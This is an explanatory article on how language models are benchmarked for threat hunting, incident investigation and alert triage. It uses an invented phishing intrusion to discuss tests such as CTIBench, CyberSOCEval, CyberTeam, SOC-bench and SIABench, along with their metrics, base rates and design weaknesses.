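# Evaluating language models on threat hunting and incident investigation

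## What defenders do, and the single-question tests used first

Threat hunting and incident investigation are the parts of computer security that deal with attackers who may already be inside an organisation's systems. In most large organisations, this work is done by a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches for attacks and responds to them. SOCs now give parts of the work to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can read logs, write database queries and draft reports. To test how well a model does this, researchers give it the records of an attack and compare its answers with what they already know happened, the ground truth.

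The first tests of language models on this work were exams in which the model answered one question at a time. How much such an exam can reveal depends on what defenders do, so this section starts with their job.

### One small intrusion

In an invented but ordinary case, a clerk in the accounts department opens a spreadsheet attached to an email that seems to come from a supplier. The spreadsheet starts a script in PowerShell, a command language that comes with Windows. The script downloads a password-stealing program from an internet address, and the program finds the password of an administrator who once signed in to the clerk's computer. Forty minutes later, the attacker uses that password to sign in to a file server and begins copying contracts.

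Each step leaves telemetry, the records that computers, networks and cloud services produce about their own activity. The mail server logs the message, the workstation logs the spreadsheet program launching PowerShell, the firewall logs the connection, and the sign-in service logs the administrator's sign-in to the file server. Almost everything else in those logs is harmless, and there is far too much of it for people to read, so software filters the logs and raises an alert, an automatic warning that some recorded activity may be an attack. On Monday, a rule that detects office programs starting scripts raises an alert within a minute or two.

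The alert joins a queue, and an analyst begins triage, which means deciding which alerts are real and which to handle first. An alert about a spreadsheet running a script may be a false alarm, because some accountants' spreadsheets do this for legitimate reasons. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) advises against working on a first come, first served basis. The guide, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-61 Rev. 3, suggests prioritising by factors such as how much the affected machine matters, how far the attacker has got and how easily the organisation could recover.

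Precision and recall measure how well a person or a model sorts alerts. Suppose a team receives 200 alerts on Monday, and ten come from the intrusion. The analyst marks eight alerts as malicious, and six of those really are. Precision is the share of marked alerts that are malicious, here 6/8 or 75%. Recall is the share of malicious alerts that the analyst marked, here 6/10 or 60%. The team wastes time on false alarms when precision is low and can miss an attacker when recall is low.

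*Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026) reports that analysts at one large SOC want a model to reach 98% precision before it automatically closes alerts as harmless, and 99% before it moves alerts to the front of the queue. The study's test data held 42,686 alerts from a single week. If a model closed 20,000 of them at 98% precision, about 400 of the closed alerts would still not be harmless.

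No alert fires for the file server, because a sign-in with the right name and password looks like any other. Finding the intrusion takes threat hunting, which means searching telemetry for an attack that no alert has confirmed. Some papers use the term more broadly, for the whole defensive workflow. A hunter might reason that if the attacker stole passwords from the clerk's workstation, the records should show sign-ins from that workstation by accounts that had never used it before. Nelson and colleagues recommend checking other likely targets as well as the machines already known to be affected, and warn that a superficial check can let an incident continue indefinitely elsewhere.

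The easiest thing to search for is an indicator, a trace that points to an attack. The address that the script contacted is one, and so is the hash of the password stealer (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents). Indicators go stale quickly, because an attacker can rent a new address in minutes. Habits change more slowly, and for these the field shares a vocabulary: ATT&CK, a public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. ATT&CK lists attackers' goals as tactics and the ways of reaching them as techniques, and gives each technique a number. In its terms, the Monday intrusion looks like this:

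| What the attacker did | Where it left a record | Tactic | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emailed the clerk a malicious spreadsheet | Mail server | Initial Access | Phishing (T1566) |
| Ran a PowerShell script | Workstation | Execution | Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059) |
| Stole the administrator's password from the workstation | Workstation | Credential Access | OS Credential Dumping (T1003) |
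| Signed in to the file server | Sign-in service | Lateral Movement | Remote Services (T1021) |

In an incident investigation, the team uses the records to work out what the attacker did, in what order and on which machines. In NIST's account, the team also looks for the underlying cause and preserves the evidence as it works. Attribution is the attempt to identify who was responsible. The team might compare the password stealer and its address with earlier campaigns, but might never get an answer.

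In containment, someone isolates the workstation and disables the administrator's account to stop the attack from spreading. Eradication removes what the attacker left behind. Recovery returns the systems to normal use, for instance by restoring them from backups, which the team should first check for signs of the same attack.

These stages overlap and sometimes conflict. If the team cuts off the workstation at once, it may never learn that the attacker has reached the file server, but if it watches for an hour, the attacker steals more contracts. Nelson and colleagues describe this trade-off, warn that deliberate delay can be dangerous, and leave the choice to the organisation.

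NIST's previous incident response guide, from 2012, described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. Incidents were fairly rare then, and a team usually finished within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and the 2025 guide arranges the work under six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response itself. The new guide no longer explains how to carry out each step, because the details change too often and differ too much between organisations. Anyone building a test therefore has to look elsewhere for a standard of how an investigation should go.

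A language model can help with this work by answering an analyst's questions. It can also work as an agent, choosing and running tools in a loop until it submits a result. Given the Monday alert, an agent might query the workstation's log, pick out the download address, search the firewall records for other machines that contacted it, and write up what it found. The software that supplies the model's tools, instructions and memory is called the agent framework. In this example, it would include the connection to the log database and perhaps a cap on the number of queries.

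### Single-question tests

A single-question test involves no loop. Each item supplies all the material needed, and the model answers once.

Alam, Bhusal and colleagues (2024) at the Rochester Institute of Technology built *CTIBench*, an early and widely used test of threat intelligence, the analysed knowledge about attackers and their methods that helps a SOC interpret what it sees. It has five tasks. The largest has 2,500 multiple-choice questions, most of which GPT-4o drafted from reference pages and people then checked. Two tasks of 1,000 items each use public descriptions of software vulnerabilities from 2024. In one, the model names the underlying programming weakness from a catalogue of more than 900, and in the other it rates the severity on a standard ten-point scale. The remaining two tasks are smaller, with 60 items that ask for ATT&CK techniques and 50 on attribution.

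One of the paper's examples of technique extraction describes Janicab, a malicious program for Macs. Janicab carried a valid Apple developer signature, captured audio and screenshots, and used a scheduled job to stay on the machine. The right answer consists of four technique numbers: T1123 (Audio Capture), T1113 (Screen Capture), T1053 (Scheduled Task) and T1553 (Subvert Trust Controls). Grading combines precision *P* and recall *R* into a single figure, F1:

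$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A model that lists three of the four correct techniques and two wrong ones has a precision of 3/5, a recall of 3/4 and an F1 of 0.67. (The benchmark pools the counts over all the items before it applies the formula.)

In 2024, GPT-4 had the best scores on most of these tasks, with 71.0% on multiple choice, 72.0% on weaknesses and an F1 of 0.64 on techniques. Gemini 1.5 did best on severity, with an average error of 1.09 points. All five models tested overrated severity more often than they underrated it.

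Scores had risen only modestly by January 2026. In Cisco's *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026), GPT-5 scored 81.9% on multiple choice. Cisco's own model, which is very small by current standards, had the top score for weaknesses, 75.3%. GPT-4.1 had the best technique score, an F1 of about 0.70, while the newer GPT-5 scored 0.58. The technique test has only sixty items, so this difference is weak evidence that GPT-4.1 is better at the task. The leading laboratories have since released stronger models.

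The multiple-choice task probably measures memory in part. When Alam and colleagues told models to reason before answering, scores did not consistently improve, and the researchers guessed that the questions mostly require memorised facts.

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) tests models on material closer to the raw data a SOC works with. Researchers at Meta and the security company CrowdStrike ran samples of Windows malware in a sandbox, an isolated machine where malware can do no damage, and kept the automatic report of each sample's processes, files and connections. A Llama model drafted questions about these reports, a second model removed bad ones, and security experts reviewed all the remaining questions. This produced 609 malware questions. Another 588 questions cover 45 published threat reports, which the model being tested receives as page images.

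The paper prints a shortened sample item that resembles the Monday intrusion. A command prompt starts a program called invoice_scanner.exe, a connection goes out to an internet address, and the model must choose which method to use first to check whether that address belongs to the attacker's control infrastructure. The options are searching historical domain-name records, analyzing the machine's memory, reviewing the firewall's list of permitted traffic, and looking at the sandbox screenshots. Real items include the full report, which can fill 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), and offer more options, several of which may be correct.

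An answer counts only if it contains every correct option and no wrong one. If A, C and D are correct, a model that picks only A and C scores zero. The paper also gives a more lenient measure, the Jaccard score, which is the number of options in both the model's answer and the correct answer, divided by the number in either. In this example it would be 2/3.

Exact grading leaves very little to luck. If a guesser picks at random how many of nine options to tick, and then which ones, the chance of hitting a particular set of *K* correct options is

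$$\frac{1}{9}\cdot\frac{1}{\binom{9}{K}}$$

For a question with three correct options, the chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 756, and the average over the malware questions is 0.63%. A guesser who always ticks exactly one box does better, at 4.3%, because about 39% of the questions have only one correct option.

The models that Deason and colleagues tested scored 23–34% on malware and 43–53% on threat reports. They clearly extracted a good deal from the material, and the answers marked wrong were not necessarily worthless. Extra reasoning before answering helped models much less here than it does in mathematics and coding. The authors suspect this is because the models lack training in security analysis.

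Newer malware scores are in much the same range, but the comparison is limited. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, ran 478 of the 609 questions on models from the security company Alias Robotics and on the small open model that one of them is built on. The small model, with 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), scored 20.3%, and the company's largest, with 800 billion, scored 29.7%. The run included no models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so it is still unclear how the strongest current systems would do.

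### What the exam leaves out

The analyst with the Monday alert had to choose between opening the mail log and the sign-in log, and she had to think to ask who else received the spreadsheet. At some point she also had to decide whether to close the case, keep investigating or wake somebody senior.

CyberSOCEval items require none of these decisions, which is the main complaint in *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne. SentinelLABS objects that the test has no competing alerts or follow-up questions, and that a model never has to search for log sources or judge when to stop, escalate or change course. It makes a similar objection to CTIBench, where a model never has to weigh conflicting evidence or revise a hypothesis. Both tests supply the right question and the relevant evidence, and a wrong answer has no consequences. SentinelLABS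 would prefer tests that penalize requests for more data and missed signals, and in which "I don't know, let me check" is sometimes the best reply.

SentinelOne sells security products and competes with CrowdStrike, so it has an interest in how buyers read these scores. Its central objection still holds, since anyone can check it against the sample items, but some of the supporting claims are less accurate. SentinelLABS says in its summary that all of today's benchmarks use language models to evaluate other language models. CTIBench and CyberSOCEval used models to draft questions, but nearly all of the grading uses answer keys, and people check the attribution answers. SentinelLABS also calls CTIBench another multiple-choice exam, though only one of its five tasks is multiple choice. The malware scores it quotes for CyberSOCEval, from the teens to the high twenties, are out of date because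 Microsoft researchers found a bug in the test's code, and Deason and colleagues corrected the results in October 2025.

According to a 2026 survey, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, performance on structured threat-intelligence tests does not predict performance on open-ended analyst work. Deason and colleagues acknowledge that multiple choice is an imperfect proxy for work in which a system must compose its own response and decide when to act. They also say that their scores should not be used to predict how a system will perform in a particular SOC. They claim only that the scores help to rank systems against one another.

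The format has advantages for that purpose. A run needs only one prompt per question, with no simulated network or tools, and a few lines of code can grade it exactly. With 609 questions, a score of 30% has a 95% margin of error of just under four percentage points, which is small enough to tell a clearly better model from a worse one.

Fixed inputs also make it much easier to isolate the effect of a single change than in an investigation where every query depends on the result of the one before. Deason and colleagues found that scores rose by 5 to 10 points when they supplied the threat reports as extracted text instead of page images, but barely changed when they cut the malware reports down to the essential fields.

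A poor result is probably more informative than a good one, because a model that cannot recognise credential theft in a written description is unlikely to recognise it in a raw log.

These tests are not always cheap or repeatable, though. At 128,000 tokens per report, a full run of the malware half of CyberSOCEval would require nearly 80 million input tokens. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) omits that half because its models were trained on sequences of at most 8,000 tokens.

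The same model's score on the same test can differ between reports. *RedSage* (2026), which presents another security-trained model, gives GPT-5 a score of 76.5% on CTIBench's multiple-choice questions, compared with 81.9% in Cisco's report, presumably because the two teams used different prompts or settings.

Deason and colleagues hope to add a test of triage and response, which they say is difficult because analysts' judgements about which threat to handle first are partly subjective. The right order also depends on the business, for example on whether the file server in the Monday case holds contracts or canteen menus. Such a test has to give the model that context, and its builders have to define in advance what counts as a good decision.

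## Modelling an investigation as a chain of dependent tasks

An early mistake in an investigation can undermine every later step, whereas a wrong answer in an exam loses only one mark. In the Monday intrusion, an analyst who mistook the password stealer for ordinary adware would have no reason to ask which accounts it had exposed, and the whole investigation could fail. CyberTeam is a benchmark meant to include this kind of dependence between tasks. *Benchmarking LLMs in an Embodied Environment for Blue Team Threat Hunting* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) described the first version in May 2025. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presented a revised version, and ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, published that paper in 2026. "Blue team" means defenders, and both papers use "threat hunting" broadly, to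 cover everything from reading a report to patching a server.

### Thirty tasks in four stages

CyberTeam divides this work into 30 tasks:

| Stage | Tasks | Instances | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat attribution | 9 | 137,184 | Which malware, addresses, victims and attackers a text points to |
| Behaviour analysis | 9 | 130,365 | What the attacker did on the machines, and in what order |
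| Prioritisation | 7 | 118,482 | How easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, and how much harm would follow |
| Response and mitigation | 5 | 66,262 | What to block, change or patch |

The material comes from 23 sources, including the US National Vulnerability Database, ATT&CK, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal and reports by security companies such as Mandiant. The total of 452,293 is the number of task instances, each pairing a piece of text with one task, so a report that contains answers for six tasks is counted six times.

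The stages form what Meng and colleagues call a dependency chain. If *x* is the original text, the answer to task *i* is

$$y_i = f_i\left(x,\; y_{j_1}, \dots, y_{j_m}\right)$$

where the *y*'s in the brackets are the answers to the earlier tasks that this one needs, and *f* is the series of operations that the task calls for. (The paper writes only *x* inside the brackets and explains in words that the answers pass down the chain.) To rate how complex an attack is, for instance, the model needs its earlier findings about file activity and about which user or process ran the attacker's code. To suggest a defensive tool, it needs the list of ATT&CK techniques. Tasks within one stage can often run in parallel.

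The order of the stages is debatable. CyberTeam has the model name the attacking group in the first stage, before it has analysed the group's behaviour, although analysts recognise groups partly by how they behave. The prioritisation stage is also narrower than its name suggests. The model rates software vulnerabilities on the attributes of the standard severity scale, but does not have to prioritise a queue of alerts.

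### What the modules do

Each task calls one or more of nine operational modules. Most of them are prompts to the model under test, with a fixed format for the reply:

- Entity extraction lists the attackers, malware, addresses and vulnerabilities that a text names.
- Summarisation cuts a report down to three to five sentences.
- Span localisation copies out the exact phrase that describes, say, the method of compromise.
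- Similarity matching decides whether two descriptions, such as "Eastern European" and "Russian-speaking", refer to the same origin.
- Mapping turns prose into linked pairs, for example a program and the domain it contacts.
- Classification assigns a category.
- Pattern parsing uses ordinary code to find strings in the shape of an address, a file hash or a vulnerability number.
- Calculation applies the published severity formula.
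- Retrieval searches for outside documents and has the model write its answer from them.

Only retrieval adds information that the original text lacks. It searches an index of vulnerability entries, ATT&CK profiles, malware analyses, government advisories and company reports, and for newer threats it can query outside services such as VirusTotal. The surrounding software rejects answers that the retrieved passages do not support. It also prompts the model again when, for instance, entity extraction returns a malformed list.

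### One report through the chain

Liu and colleagues illustrate the chain with a report much like the Monday intrusion. In the report, monitoring software flagged odd domain-name lookups from one machine in December 2024. A user of that machine had opened an emailed attachment, Invoice_April2025.doc, and a disguised PowerShell script had contacted the attacker's server. The attacker had then harvested passwords from the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles sign-ins, and moved to other machines over the network's file-sharing protocol.

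The table sets the outputs in their illustration beside the tasks, modules and metrics from the benchmark's task list that fit them best.

| Stage | Task | Modules | Output | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Infrastructure extraction | Entity extraction, pattern parsing, summarisation | Two attacker domains | F1 |
| Attribution | Actor identification | Entity extraction, retrieval, mapping | APT41 or TA505 (two known hacking groups) | F1 |
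| Behaviour | Technique extraction | Retrieval, mapping | T1566.001 (email attachment), T1059.001 (PowerShell), T1003.001 (LSASS memory) | F1 |
| Prioritisation | Impact classification | Summarisation, classification | High | Accuracy |
| Response | Playbook recommendation | Retrieval, summarisation | Isolate the affected machine | Hit@10 |
| Response | Security control adjustment | Retrieval, summarisation | Block the attacker's domain | Text similarity |

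The retrieval module searches for the extracted domains and the name of the attachment. The results help the model propose a group and match "LSASS dump" to a technique number. The techniques then support the severity label, and the last stage turns all of these findings into actions. If the model gives severity as a number instead of a label, the grader measures its distance from the official score.

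In the illustration, the attacker's domain is a variant of "evilcorp", but the final step blocks "evilcrop", presumably a typo in the figure. In a real firewall, this rule would fail to block the attacker's domain, but the error would barely lower a score based on text similarity.

More importantly for what CyberTeam can measure, the example's input, labelled a threat log, describes an investigation that is largely over. It contains the words "Investigation revealed that", and somebody has already connected the email to the script, the script to the stolen passwords and the passwords to the other machines. The model has to sort, label and look up those findings.

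### How much the chain helps

Meng and colleagues compare the chain with three common ways of prompting a model, which they group as open-ended reasoning. In-context learning puts five or ten solved examples in the prompt. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model reason step by step before it answers. Tree-of-thought prompting has the model explore several lines of reasoning and keep the most plausible one.

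In the 2025 version, all eleven models scored highest with the chain on all five response tasks. In the conference version, GPT-5.1, which newer OpenAI models have since overtaken, scored 92.7 on playbook recommendation with the chain and 90.5 with the best open-ended method. On patch code, where the model writes a fix and automatic tests check it, the scores were 88.7 and 77.6.

The playbook metric, Hit@10, is lenient. An item counts as correct if at least one of the model's ten highest-ranked suggestions is right. A score of 92.7 means this happened in about 93% of cases. The other nine suggestions could be useless or harmful without affecting the score.

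The tables also contain patterns that independent measurements would almost never produce. The 2025 version gives 25 response scores for Llama 4 Scout (five prompting set-ups on five tasks), and every one is exactly 10.0 points below the score of Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model. GPT-5.1's four scores above are each exactly 1.3 points higher than those of o4-mini, an older OpenAI model. The May 2025 paper lists five scores for o3 when prompted with in-context examples, and the next version lists the same five scores for o4-mini. Meng and colleagues do not explain any of this, though a mistake in compiling the tables might account for it. The code is public, so the benchmark could be rerun. Until it is, the scores are weak evidence about any particular model, and gaps of two or three points deserve almost no weight.

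The gains are largest on tasks that combine many pieces of evidence. On event-sequence reconstruction, in which the model writes a timeline of the attack, the chain beat chain-of-thought and tree-of-thought prompting by over 20%. The first version of the paper reports this gain for GPT-4o, and a later version reports it for o4-mini. The difference was smaller on self-contained classifications, such as whether an attack works over the network or needs physical access. One would expect this pattern if dependence between steps were the main difficulty.

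The trouble is the way CyberTeam grades timelines. It uses BERTScore, which represents each word of an answer as a vector that reflects the word's context, and then finds the closest word anywhere in the reference text. With answer words *a* and reference words *r*, the definition in the paper is

$$\text{BERTScore} = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_i \max_j \cos(\mathbf{a}_i, \mathbf{r}_j)$$

A timeline that puts the password theft before the phishing email uses nearly the same words as the correct one, so it can score nearly as well. The sum also runs only over the words in the model's answer, so leaving out an event is not penalised. A 20% improvement in BERTScore shows that the model's wording moved closer to the reference, but the measure is a poor way to tell whether the model got more events into the right order. *CyberThreat-Eval*, a benchmark of analysts' work with threat intelligence, instead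 measures factual accuracy directly, along with the quality of the content and the cost of producing it.

The chain of tasks takes more time and tokens than simple prompting. For a playbook recommendation, GPT-5.1 took 61 seconds and about 2,900 tokens with chain-of-thought prompting, and 71 seconds and 5,600 tokens with the chain of tasks. Tree-of-thought prompting took 90 seconds and 6,200 tokens but still scored below the chain of tasks. So if the scores are right, a longer answer is not enough to explain the gain.

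### Order or information

Even taken at face value, these results don't show why the chain outperforms the other methods. It imposes an order on the work, but it also gives the model documents that the other methods don't.

The paper's own examples suggest that the improvement came from the retrieved documents. When GPT-4o planned a response to LockBit, a family of ransomware, with chain-of-thought prompting, it gave generic advice to isolate machines, check backups and notify people. With the modules, it retrieved a US government advisory about LockBit and recommended offline backups and measures against double extortion, in which the attacker also threatens to publish stolen data. An analyst would prefer the second plan, but any model with a search tool might have produced it without a dependency chain.

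The search may even return the answer. One response task asks which security advisories go with a threat, and the index contains security advisories. Meng and colleagues build the index from the same collection of sources as the test items, and they do not mention excluding an item's own source document when they describe the retrieval module. If they did not exclude it, part of the comparison is between a system that can look up the answer and one that cannot.

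They did run an ablation, an experiment that removes one module at a time and leaves everything else unchanged. These are the results for GPT-5.1 on the two tasks above:

| Set-up | Playbook recommendation | Patch code |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-ended prompting | 90.5 | 77.6 |
| Full chain | 92.7 | 88.7 |
| Chain without span localisation | 88.9 | 84.6 |
| Chain without entity extraction | 73.4 | 62.7 |
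| Chain without summarisation | 70.3 | 53.5 |
| Chain without retrieval | 61.9 | 58.0 |

Without retrieval, the chain scores 28.6 points lower than a plain prompt on playbooks and 19.6 lower on patch code. It also falls below chain-of-thought prompting on the other three response tasks. This is more likely because removing retrieval breaks the pipeline than because order without information does harm. The response tasks use only retrieval and summarisation, so without retrieval the last step can only summarise what the earlier steps passed down, whereas a plain prompt would let GPT-5.1 answer from its own knowledge. The ablation therefore shows how much the chain depends on each of its parts, but gives little evidence of how much each part would add to a capable model working alone.

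Meng and colleagues tested the chain with and without retrieval, but they tested the open-ended methods only without it. Giving the retrieved passages to a model with chain-of-thought prompting, then comparing its score with that of the full chain, would measure the value of the structure.

One row of the table does support the idea of a dependency. Only tasks before the five response tasks use entity extraction, but removing it lowers scores by 19 points on playbooks and 26 on patch code, so something the early stages produce must matter at the end. It may just be good search terms, since a search for "LockBit" will find better documents than a search for a whole paragraph. Span localisation, which seven of the nine behaviour-analysis tasks use, makes a difference of only about four points, which is small for a stage that the whole response is supposed to depend on.

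### Whose earlier answers

In a test with linked steps, each step can use either the model's own earlier answers or the correct ones. The first method measures performance across the whole process, and the second measures how good the model is at each step. Using both lets evaluators work out how much of a bad recommendation came from the model's earlier mistakes.

CyberTeam appears to use only the first method. Meng and colleagues write that each output passes to later tasks, and their failure analysis traces how some errors affect those tasks. Entity extraction tends to miss malware when the name is buried in a file path or when a security company uses its own alias for it, which makes both the attribution and the response plan worse. When the indicators are ambiguous, retrieval can return a document that shares many words with the report but concerns something else, and the model then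 recommends an outdated or unsuitable fix. No experiment gives the model correct earlier answers, so the paper cannot show how often either kind of error determines the outcome.

Such an experiment could use only some of the data. The smallest task, detecting credential theft, has 2,492 instances, while technique extraction has 28,292. At most 2,492 texts can therefore have a known answer for every task, and the number may be much lower, so most of the benchmark consists of partial chains.

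The human evaluation also raises doubts about how tightly the stages depend on one another. Three security analysts accepted or rejected outputs from five models. For GPT-5.1, they accepted 73.6% of the reconstructed timelines, the lowest figure for that model, and 93.4% of the playbook recommendations, the highest. Its acceptance rate averaged 78% over the four behaviour tasks they judged and 90% over the three response tasks. If the responses depended on the behaviour analysis, they should be acceptable less often than the analysis, or at best about as often. Perhaps standard advice such as "isolate the machine" suits most incidents, even when the timeline is wrong. Or perhaps the analysts judged different incidents at different stages, which the paper does not specify. The paper also gives no acceptance rates for open-ended prompting, so the analysts' verdicts cannot confirm that the chain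 improved the outputs.

An experiment in the first version came closer to the decisions an investigator makes. Liu and colleagues gave models a threat log and a target task and asked them to pick from the full list the tasks they would need to complete first. The best model, o3, reached an F1 of only 64% when the target was finding the right advisories. In a companion test, models had to choose the modules for each step. Gemini Pro averaged over 75%, while a Llama model with 90 billion parameters struggled to reach 50%. When the task was to identify the attacker, Claude skipped retrieval and produced the name of a group. These models are now old, and the result may not hold for current ones. Meng and colleagues dropped the experiment from the revised paper. Their version lets the model choose which tasks to perform at each stage but does not score those choices.

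### Reports instead of logs

CyberTeam's input is text that people have written about attacks and vulnerabilities, so its scores depend on that text being right. When Meng and colleagues tested this by inserting or substituting random characters and words in 10% of the input, performance fell by less than 5%. Even with the chain, it fell much further when they used a paraphrasing program to shift the text's meaning.

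The researchers conclude that models struggle with altered meaning and that defenders need carefully written reports. The second conclusion seems right, but the first is harder to establish because the researchers describe no check that the original answers still fitted the altered texts. If a paraphrase turns "the attacker stole passwords" into "the attacker reset passwords", a careful reader should give a different answer, and the answer key will mark it wrong. The experiment does show that the model has no other source to check when the report is misleading, whereas the analyst on Monday could have opened the sign-in log.

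Other designs keep the written report and add attack data to check it against. In *CTI-REALM*, by Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, an agent reads threat reports, queries the available data and writes a rule to detect the attack. The benchmark has ground truth from emulated attacks on Linux machines and cloud systems, so a misreading of the report can show up as a rule that misses the attack.

### One attack, with the story withheld

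*Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (Cai, DeStefano and colleagues, 2026) proposes SOC-bench, a benchmark for multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents share the work. Its five tasks are all set within a single ransomware attack, modelled on the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline operator. The paper presents a design and reports no model results.

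The researchers, at Pennsylvania State University, set out five principles. The benchmark should copy the work of existing SOCs, so it uses a real attack and gives the AI no more knowledge than the human team would have had. It should give no hints about how the tasks relate to one another. It should grade outcomes and ignore methods, because an AI system may work well in ways no person would. Its data should be as flawed as real data, with false, late and missing alerts. It should not assume any current AI technique. The researchers give retrieval as an example, which is part of the test in CyberTeam.

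The five tasks have animal code names:

| Task | What the system must establish | How the design scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Fox | Whether scattered activity is one large attack, and whether it looks like ransomware | Up to 3 points per judgement at each stage, with full marks only for well-evidenced answers |
| Goat | Which files the attacker encrypted, and with what effect | 2 points for the exact file, 1 for the right directory |
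| Mouse | Whether data left the network, when, and how much | Start time within 5 minutes, volume within 10 gigabytes |
| Tiger | How the attacker got in and how the events connect | Half of the marks for the point of entry |
| Panda | Which machines or accounts to contain | Negative marks for wrong or missing actions, though inaction can be correct |

The attack unfolds in stages of about 30 minutes. Fox awards up to 3 points per stage for judging the scale of the attack and 39 points in all, which implies 13 stages, or six and a half hours. At each stage the system receives raw data such as firewall logs, recorded network traffic and Windows event files in their original binary format. Nobody tells it that an attack is under way. Complaints from staff who cannot open their files arrive late, and in Tiger a system loses five points for citing them as evidence, because by then the attacker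 has already succeeded.

In SOC-bench, the dependence between tasks arises from the incident itself. If the system finds in Fox that one account is signing in to many machines, it can use that finding to trace the entry point in Tiger and to choose which account to disable in Panda. CyberTeam would pass the finding on automatically, whereas in SOC-bench the system has to notice that it is relevant. The two designs also order the work differently, since Cai and colleagues treat Tiger, which covers attribution, as the final phase of the response.

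The draft is not always consistent with its own principles. According to the description of Tiger, agents can use their results from Fox and Goat as evidence, which is the kind of hint the second principle forbids. The builders would have to remove such lines from whatever the system receives.

A more serious problem is that the attack is famous, so a model that recognises it could name the entry point from memory. Colonial Pipeline is covered by a Wikipedia page and several government reports, and the design paper itself gives a VPN (a remote-access connection) as an example of how such attacks begin. Without offering any evidence, the model would still get 25 of Tiger's 50 marks for that part. An invented attack would prevent this but violate the first principle, which requires a real one. Using a single incident also makes it hard to tell skill from luck, no matter how many points are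 awarded.

Cai and colleagues would face the same difficulty as Meng and colleagues in explaining a failure. If a system isolates the wrong machines in Panda, it may have misjudged the trade-offs, or it may have misread the attack hours earlier in Fox. Rerunning Panda with the correct findings from Fox would help show which, but it would also give the system the hints that SOC-bench is designed to withhold. The rerun would therefore have to be a separate experiment, reported alongside the main score.

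## Sorting alerts and deciding what comes first

When the alert about the clerk's spreadsheet reaches the front of the queue, the analyst has to decide whether it is real and how urgent the incident is for this organisation. She may also need to know how severe the software flaw behind an attack is. The answers can conflict. An attacker might exploit a critical flaw on a test machine that holds nothing of value, while the Monday intrusion exploits no software flaw and the company loses its contracts. Benchmarks often merge these judgements. For example, CyberTeam's prioritisation tasks rate software flaws but never rank incidents.

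### How rare real attacks are

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, measured how many alerts come from real attacks at one SOC, that of a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. They sorted 14.4 million network alerts, from December 2020 to July 2022, by cause:

| Cause | Meaning | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| True attack | The attacker broke in or did damage | 0.01% |
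| Attack attempt | The attacker tried and failed | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | The rule worked as intended, but the activity had a legitimate reason | 48.91% |
| Unknown | The researchers could not tell | 23.72% |

Benign triggers are hard for a model because the legitimate reason for the activity is often not in the logs. The most persistent apparent attacker in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up, but not documented, to test the centre's blocking system. SOC staff interviewed for *99% False Positives* by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) attributed most of their false alarms to benign triggers.

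The share of alerts that come from true attacks is the base rate, and it largely determines how useful a model's warnings are. Suppose a million alerts arrive and 0.01% of them, or 100, are true attacks. A model catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It returns 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so its precision is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%$$

On a balanced test, where half of the alerts are real, the same model would have 97% accuracy and 99% precision. Accuracy on a balanced test is therefore a poor measure of triage performance. Accuracy on the real stream is no better, because a program that closed every alert without reading it would be right 99.99% of the time.

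The model in this example could still be useful. It cuts a million alerts to about 10,000, and real attacks are about 94 times as common among those. The Illinois analysts had to handle almost 14,000 alerts a day, even after software had blocked the most obvious attacks. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, they would have about 140 a day to check. But for half of the flagged alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to roughly one in 10,000.

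The figure of 0.01% comes from one SOC and covers only network alerts. It also does not show how unevenly attacks produce alerts. One break-in through a misconfigured database produced 1,101 of the 1,114 true-attack alerts, and two other attacks produced the remaining 13. A model could catch 98.8% of the true alerts and still miss two of the three attacks, so a triage test should count attacks as well as alerts. Four of the 11 attacks that Yang and colleagues traced over a longer period could not have been caught from network alerts.

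### Triage tests with plenty of attacks

Attacks usually make up a far larger share of research datasets than of real alert streams. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) cites a dataset in which attacks make up 40% of the test data.

The triage part of SIABench has a similar mix, with 55 real alerts and 80 false ones. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, built it from two public collections of recorded network traffic. They cut the recordings into pieces of about 10,000 packets and ran two standard intrusion detectors over them. The model receives one resulting alert and the matching piece of traffic, examines the traffic with command-line tools, and answers "true positive" or "false positive".

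| Model | Real alerts caught (of 55) | False alarms (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 51 | 12 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47 | 34 |

GPT-5's result is impressive, but 80 benign alerts are too few to show how it would do in a SOC. A model that raises false alarms on 3.7% of benign alerts, or 37,000 per million, would still classify 80 of them without a mistake about one time in twenty. Showing with 95% confidence that a model's false-alarm rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 benign alerts with no errors.

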